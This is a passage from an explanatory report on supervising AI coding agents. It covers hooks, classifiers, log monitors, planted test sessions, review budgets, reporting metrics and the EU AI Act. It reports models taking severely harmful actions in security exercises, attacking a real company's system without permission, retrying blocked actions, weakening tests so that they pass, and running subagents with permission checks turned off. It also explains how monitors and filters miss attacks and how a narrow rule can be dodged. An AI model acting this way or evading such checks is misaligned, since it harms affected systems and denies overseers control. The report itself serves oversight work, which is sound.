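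So although investigators can't read motive from a log, they can learn something about it by changing one thing at a time and finding out what the behaviour depends on. This takes a lot of work, requires access to the model, and produces a judgement about which explanation fits best. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which is important because Anthropic was judging its own models.

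Testing motive in simulations is also difficult because the model may suspect that the situation is fake. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In every such run, the model seemed to believe that the situation was fake in some way. This time it was right, so the test can't show whether the model would have done the same to a system it believed was real.

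### Checks that didn't need to know the motive

Anthropic also replayed the three incidents through its checks to find out which would have caught them. One of the checks was a classifier it had built in August to detect attempts to leave a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its blocking checks of this kind catch the behaviour reliably, but it gives no error rate and built the checks with these incidents in mind.

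Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which normally stop people from using Claude for attacks, would also have blocked all three incidents. They flag so much in security exercises that Anthropic doesn't use them there.

The results for auto mode and the log monitor varied much more:

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the log monitor with the model's reasoning | Result without the reasoning |
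| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions flagged, so probably missed | About 50% flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% flagged during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, because the model wrote about the harm | Not flagged |

Auto mode would have stopped or redirected two of the three models. It did badly on the internal research model, possibly because auto mode's instructions are not to block legitimate security exercises and the session looked like one. In a small number of resampled runs, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block with a similar action, which auto mode then usually blocked too. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

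Without Mythos 5's reasoning to read, the log monitor no longer concluded that everything was simulated. But the same change would have made the monitor miss the case of the internal research model, whose tool calls and results gave little sign that anyone had been harmed. A company that wants to catch both cases should run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person read any session that either run flags.

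The most reliable checks judged what the model was doing, not why. The wording of the instructions can make this easier. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The old sentence was a factual claim that turned out to be false, and a model that found a working connection could take this as a sign that the connection was simulated. The new sentence is a safety rule, which a model breaks by going online whether or not it believes the internet is real.

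Nobody has to establish the motive before stopping the action. A company that waited to establish it would have let these sessions, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, run to the end. Motive still matters afterwards, when someone has to decide what to change.

### Could a capable model decide instead?

Models can also do much of the work described here as a person's job. A model can ask the user which branches they meant. It can apply a disputed standard to a thousand edits, perhaps more consistently than reviewers whose standards drift. Anthropic's investigation relied heavily on models to classify the results because there were too many for people to read.

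The incidents provide some support for this view. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not, so it was evidently able to reach the right answer.

In re-runs of the key moments, however, the model's reasoning raised the question of who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. Better training might change this, and so might a hook that has a second model check ownership and permission before any action on an outside system. There is no good reason to think that only a human can notice when permission is missing.

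But an agent that notices it lacks permission still doesn't have it. If it asks the engineer and she answers, she has made the decision. If it predicts her answer instead, it may be right 95% of the time, and she may be happy with the results, but in the other 5% of cases it will have deleted something she wouldn't have agreed to delete. Predicting her approval doesn't give the agent permission, just as an accountant who can predict which payments the director will approve isn't entitled to sign for them.

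The director can give the accountant that right, and the engineer can give it to an agent. She might tell it to delete any of her merged branches without asking, or to use its own judgement when a test and a program round differently. The agent's decision then counts because she authorised it in advance, and she remains responsible for the result. How much an automated check may decide therefore depends partly on how much people are willing to delegate, and they will probably delegate more as models improve.

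But she can delegate only the authority she has. If `login-old` belongs to Ben and she has no right to delete it, the agent needs permission from Ben or from someone with authority over the repository, even if it could predict their answer perfectly.

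## Assigning the work and testing that it is done

If `login-old` belongs to Ben, the engineer needs an answer from Ben, and no setting in her harness can supply it. Keeping the agent out of the secrets file takes only a short rule. Five questions can help her choose a check for each behaviour that worries her:

1. **Can someone name it in advance?** If nobody can describe the behaviour, nobody can set a program to look for it. A person reading sessions without a checklist might still notice it.
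2. **Does a single action show it?** If not, a guardrail has nothing to block, and the check has to use the whole log or several sessions.
3. **Can someone undo it?** If not, the check has to come before the action. Otherwise a later check is usually enough, and it interrupts nobody.
4. **Is the deciding fact in the record?** A hook can use a fact in the tool call, and a classifier can use one in the conversation. If only a person knows the fact, someone has to ask.
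5. **Who has the authority to judge?** If the user has it, she can approve the action herself. Otherwise the question goes to a policy owner, the person entitled to set the rule.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to evaluate and run coding agents, recommends giving each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can check it. A hook is cheaper than a classifier and easier to test, and either one leaves people more time for questions that only a person can answer.

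Here is how the questions apply to six behaviours from the engineer's project:

| Behaviour | Named in advance? | Shown by one action? | Can someone undo it? | Deciding fact in the record? | Who may judge? | Main check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Editing `.env` | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, the file path | The engineer, who has already decided | Hook |
| Using an access key that the task didn't call for | Only in general terms | Yes | Often not | Yes, the request and the tool calls | The engineer | Classifier |
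| Deleting a remote branch after a vague request | Yes | Yes | Only if someone has a copy | No, only she knows what she meant | The engineer, or Ben if it is his | Live approval |
| Loosening a test so that it accepts a wrong result | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes, across the whole log | The engineer | Monitor |
| Weakening the tests in different small ways over months | Only in part | No | Yes, with some work | Yes, across many logs | The engineer and her colleagues | Human reader |
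| Changing an expected total when nobody has chosen a rounding method | Yes | Yes | Yes, until invoices go out | No, the decision doesn't exist yet | The head of finance | Policy owner |

Most rows need a second check, such as the sandbox that backs up the hook on `.env` or a person who reads what the monitor flags. If the branch is Ben's, the engineer should refuse the request until she has asked him.

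The agent can't wait for a decision on the last row each time it runs the tests. Until the head of finance chooses a rounding method, the agent can leave the test failing and report the question.

Each check also needs a named person who keeps it working. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only to people who have control. For example, an engineer who receives alerts at night but isn't allowed to stop an agent can't fairly be held responsible for what it does next.

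Policy owners can approve without thinking, just as users can. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Some would have chosen it anyway, but the head of finance should still get the two invoice calculations as well as the agent's recommendation.

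### A weekly reading budget

Suppose a team runs 2,000 agent sessions a week. Its monitor checks all of them and flags 60, and a person needs 20 minutes to read each log. A team should replace these assumed numbers with its own.

| Logs to read | Number per week | Time |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Flagged by the monitor | 60 | 20 hours |
| Chosen at random from all sessions | 30 | 10 hours |
| Dismissed flags, reread by a second person | 6 | 2 hours |
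| Planted test sessions | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Total | 100 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

The team reads 5% of its sessions, which is nearly a full-time job. If five people shared the work, each would spend under seven hours a week on it and would stay familiar with the projects. Live approvals add only about half an hour in total, for 50 requests at 35 seconds each.

If the team has less time, it should avoid cutting the random sessions, because they are its only way to find what the monitor misses in real work. At 30 a week, the team takes ten weeks to review the 300 sessions it needs to detect a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions.

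The budget also needs a plan for weeks with a surge of flags. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at about 50 readings a week, roughly what Anthropic's staff manage. Even 600 flags would take this team ten weeks.

Many of those 600 flags would probably have the same cause, such as a model update. The team could group them by type of action and read ten from each group first. It could also agree in advance to pause unattended sessions whenever more than 120 flags are waiting, so that the agents don't add to the queue while people work through it.

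### Turning a reviewed case into a rule

When the engineer found that the agent had raised a permitted error from 0.01 to 1.00, one response was a hook that asks for approval before any edit to an existing test. That is reasonable for one session a week. In the larger team, suppose 200 sessions a week edit an existing test, and 4 of them weaken one. The team can try two versions of the rule on last week's logs before either interrupts anyone:

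| Rule | Sessions with a prompt | Weakened tests caught |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ask before any edit to an existing test | 200 | 4 of 4 |
| Ask only if the edit loosens a limit, removes a check or skips a test, and no source file has changed | 16 | 3 of 4 |

With the broad rule, only 1 prompt in 50 concerns a weakened test, so people would soon approve prompts without reading them. The narrow rule raises the share to about 1 in 5 but misses one case. The team could adopt the narrow rule and leave the missed case to the monitor. An agent could also get around the narrow rule by making a trivial change to a source file first, which is another reason to keep the monitor running.

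The path from a finding to a rule has six steps:

1. Describe the behaviour in one sentence that two reviewers would apply in the same way.
2. Search old logs for other cases, and set some of them aside.
3. Answer the five questions again, because a behaviour that someone has now described may suit a simpler check.
4. Try the rule on old logs, then let it record matches for a week without blocking anything.
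5. Test it on the cases set aside, since a rule usually does best on the examples that inspired it.
6. Turn it on, with an owner, the reason for it and a date for review.

The reason matters when someone later wants to remove the rule. A team can retire a rule if the thing it protects no longer exists, if a stronger control now covers the same action, or if nearly all its matches are legitimate work. For example, once the Git server rejects every request to delete the main branch, a hook that blocks the same request adds little.

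A rule that never fires is hard to judge, because the danger may have gone, it may be rare, or the rule may be broken. The team can test the rule by attempting the forbidden action on a dummy file or branch. If the rule works but still seems unnecessary, the team can set it to record the action instead of blocking it for a month before deleting the rule.

Exemptions need a review date even more than blocks do. Someone will probably complain about an outdated block, but nobody has a reason to mention an outdated exemption, because it makes work easier.

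### Testing the chain with planted sessions

The chain of checks can fail as a whole even when each check passes its own test. For example, a monitor may correctly flag that an agent weakened a test, but a filter may then discard the flag or a reviewer may dismiss it. A team can test the whole chain by planting sessions that contain a known problem and following them through every stage.

Airports and medical laboratories already do this. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiners know but the laboratory doesn't, alongside samples from real patients.

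For agent sessions, the test could work like this:

1. One person copies a real project and has an agent weaken a test in it, so that the log, the files and the closing message all fit together.
2. She adds the session where ordinary logs enter the system. If she put it straight into the reviewers' queue, she would test only the reviewers.
3. She keeps a private list of the planted sessions and what is wrong with each.
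4. For each one, she records whether the system collected it, the monitor flagged it, the filter kept it, and a reviewer recognised the problem and reported it. She also records the time of each step.
5. When someone reports a planted session, she tells them before they start repairing files or questioning a colleague. She also leaves it out of any count of real problems.

The test should also cover what happens after the reviewer's verdict. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. The team can plant a bad change in a test repository, have a reviewer reject it, and then try to merge it. If the merge succeeds, the review is only advisory.

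If the team planted four sessions a week, it would have 52 after three months. If its chain caught 40 of them, the catch rate would be 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 86%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness but not a small change from one quarter to the next.

Planted sessions probably make the chain look better than it is. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted problems also can't represent a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

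AI companies have tested the automated parts of their oversight chains much more than the human parts. Apollo Research has used planted failures to test both OpenAI's Codex reviewer and Anthropic's auto mode. Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent of these tests for the people who read the flags. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

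Outside assessors could help fill this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a METR pilot inside a company covered most of the questions about what monitors read and how accurate they are. It suggests extending such assessments to whether flags reach the right reviewers and whether those reviewers act in time. The results can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring.

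### What companies should report

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what companies publish about checking their own agents' logs and concludes that outsiders can't tell from this how well the whole process works. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged planted attacks, but not how many of those reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged on their own, which proves little if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

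GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of use.
2. Report the share of planted attacks that the monitoring system sends to a person.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the planted attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the reported shares mean little.

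The share of attacks that reviewers escalate is the product of the shares that pass each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company monitors 25% of its sessions, its monitor flags 90% of the attacks in those sessions, 80% of those flags survive the filter, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. Each of these numbers, except perhaps the first, might sound acceptable in a report.

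| Stage | Share that gets through | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The monitor reads the session | 25% | 250 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 225 |
| The flag survives the filter | 80% | 180 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 162 |

The company catches 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.162, or about 16% of the attacks. A perfect monitor would raise this to 18%, while doubling the coverage would raise it to 32%. The calculation is correct only if each factor is a share of the attacks that reached that stage. It also treats each session as either read or not read, though a long session can give a monitor several chances to catch an attack.

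The filter deserves particular attention because it can discard correct flags along with false ones. Mowshowitz notes in his review of Anthropic's August Risk Report that the second stage of Anthropic's pipeline cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases lost most of the true positives. If only 40% of correct flags survived the filter, the company in the example would catch 8% of attacks instead of 16%.

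GovAI asks for coverage to be broken down by type of use because an average can hide a gap. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that its monitor sampled at 0.2%. High coverage of ordinary coding sessions would not have helped catch them.

Low coverage also makes the later stages harder to test. In the example, 100 planted attacks would produce only about 18 cases for the reviewers to judge. A company that wants to measure its reviewers should therefore plant extra cases directly in their queue and report those results separately.

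Pistillo and colleagues divide detection time into the time until the monitor raises a flag, the time until a person starts reading, and the time until someone deals with the problem. They quote OpenAI's account of one incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

Nearly 90% of the delay came after a person had started to look, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped. The reviewer may have needed that time to understand what was happening. A company can shorten this stage by letting the reviewer on duty pause a run before investigating it, though this will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

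After a run is stopped, someone still has to repair any damage the agent did. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, tells them not to retry a blocked task automatically and to have someone compare what the agent did with the intended work. Developers can send the monitoring alerts to their own systems, but someone must then be responsible for reading them.

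### Two failures of assignment

Anthropic's August Risk Report describes two failures that a good classifier or a careful reviewer couldn't have prevented, because the work never reached them.

One was the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which affected about 133 million exchanges on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web, a single setting, meant only for internal use, had disabled both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so there was nothing to review. Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February.

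Anthropic could search the conversations later only because it still had the transcripts. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that similar gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely.

In the other failure, an unlogged subagent deleted cluster jobs, and people noticed only because the jobs were missing. ai.rud.is explains that an employee whose AI use wasn't logged had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started subagents with their permission checks turned off, and these subagents weren't monitored either.

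Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters when it published the report.

In both cases, the people responsible lost the block and the record at the same time. A company should therefore make blocking and recording independent, so that no single setting, account or fault can turn off both. If each is down 1% of the time, both are down for about 53 minutes a year when their failures are unrelated, but for more than three and a half days when one switch controls both.

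Complete independence is hard to achieve, because both controls often run in the same harness or answer to the same administrator. But a company can get much closer to it with a few measures:

- A separate program, under a different account, keeps the log. The agent and the guardrail can add to it but can't edit it or switch it off.
- An exemption from blocking never includes an exemption from logging. Sessions with fewer blocks need more monitoring, because the log is all that remains.
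- The harness refuses to start a session without a working log. If the log fails partway through, the harness stops before the next action that nobody can undo.
- A script attempts a harmless forbidden action every day on each system, and someone gets an alert if no block or no record appears.

The daily test takes little effort and would probably have revealed the contractor problem within a day if it had covered the rating platforms. It would also help with other silent faults. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. One planted transcript in each batch could have exposed the fault.

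The same principle applies to backups. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data, so a single failure could affect both. The engineer's backup of the repository should therefore be somewhere the agent's access keys don't work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, European law will require logs and human oversight. The EU AI Act sets these duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk:

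- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 26** covers organisations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

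The duties depend on what a system is for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall within these categories, while one that repairs an invoice program's tests normally would not.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. As the law firm Garrigues explains, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the human oversight duties for Annex III systems are otherwise unchanged.

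The three articles don't set a minimum detection rate or require planted sessions. A company preparing for 2027 could still use planted sessions to test whether the people it has assigned can notice a problem and stop the system in time.
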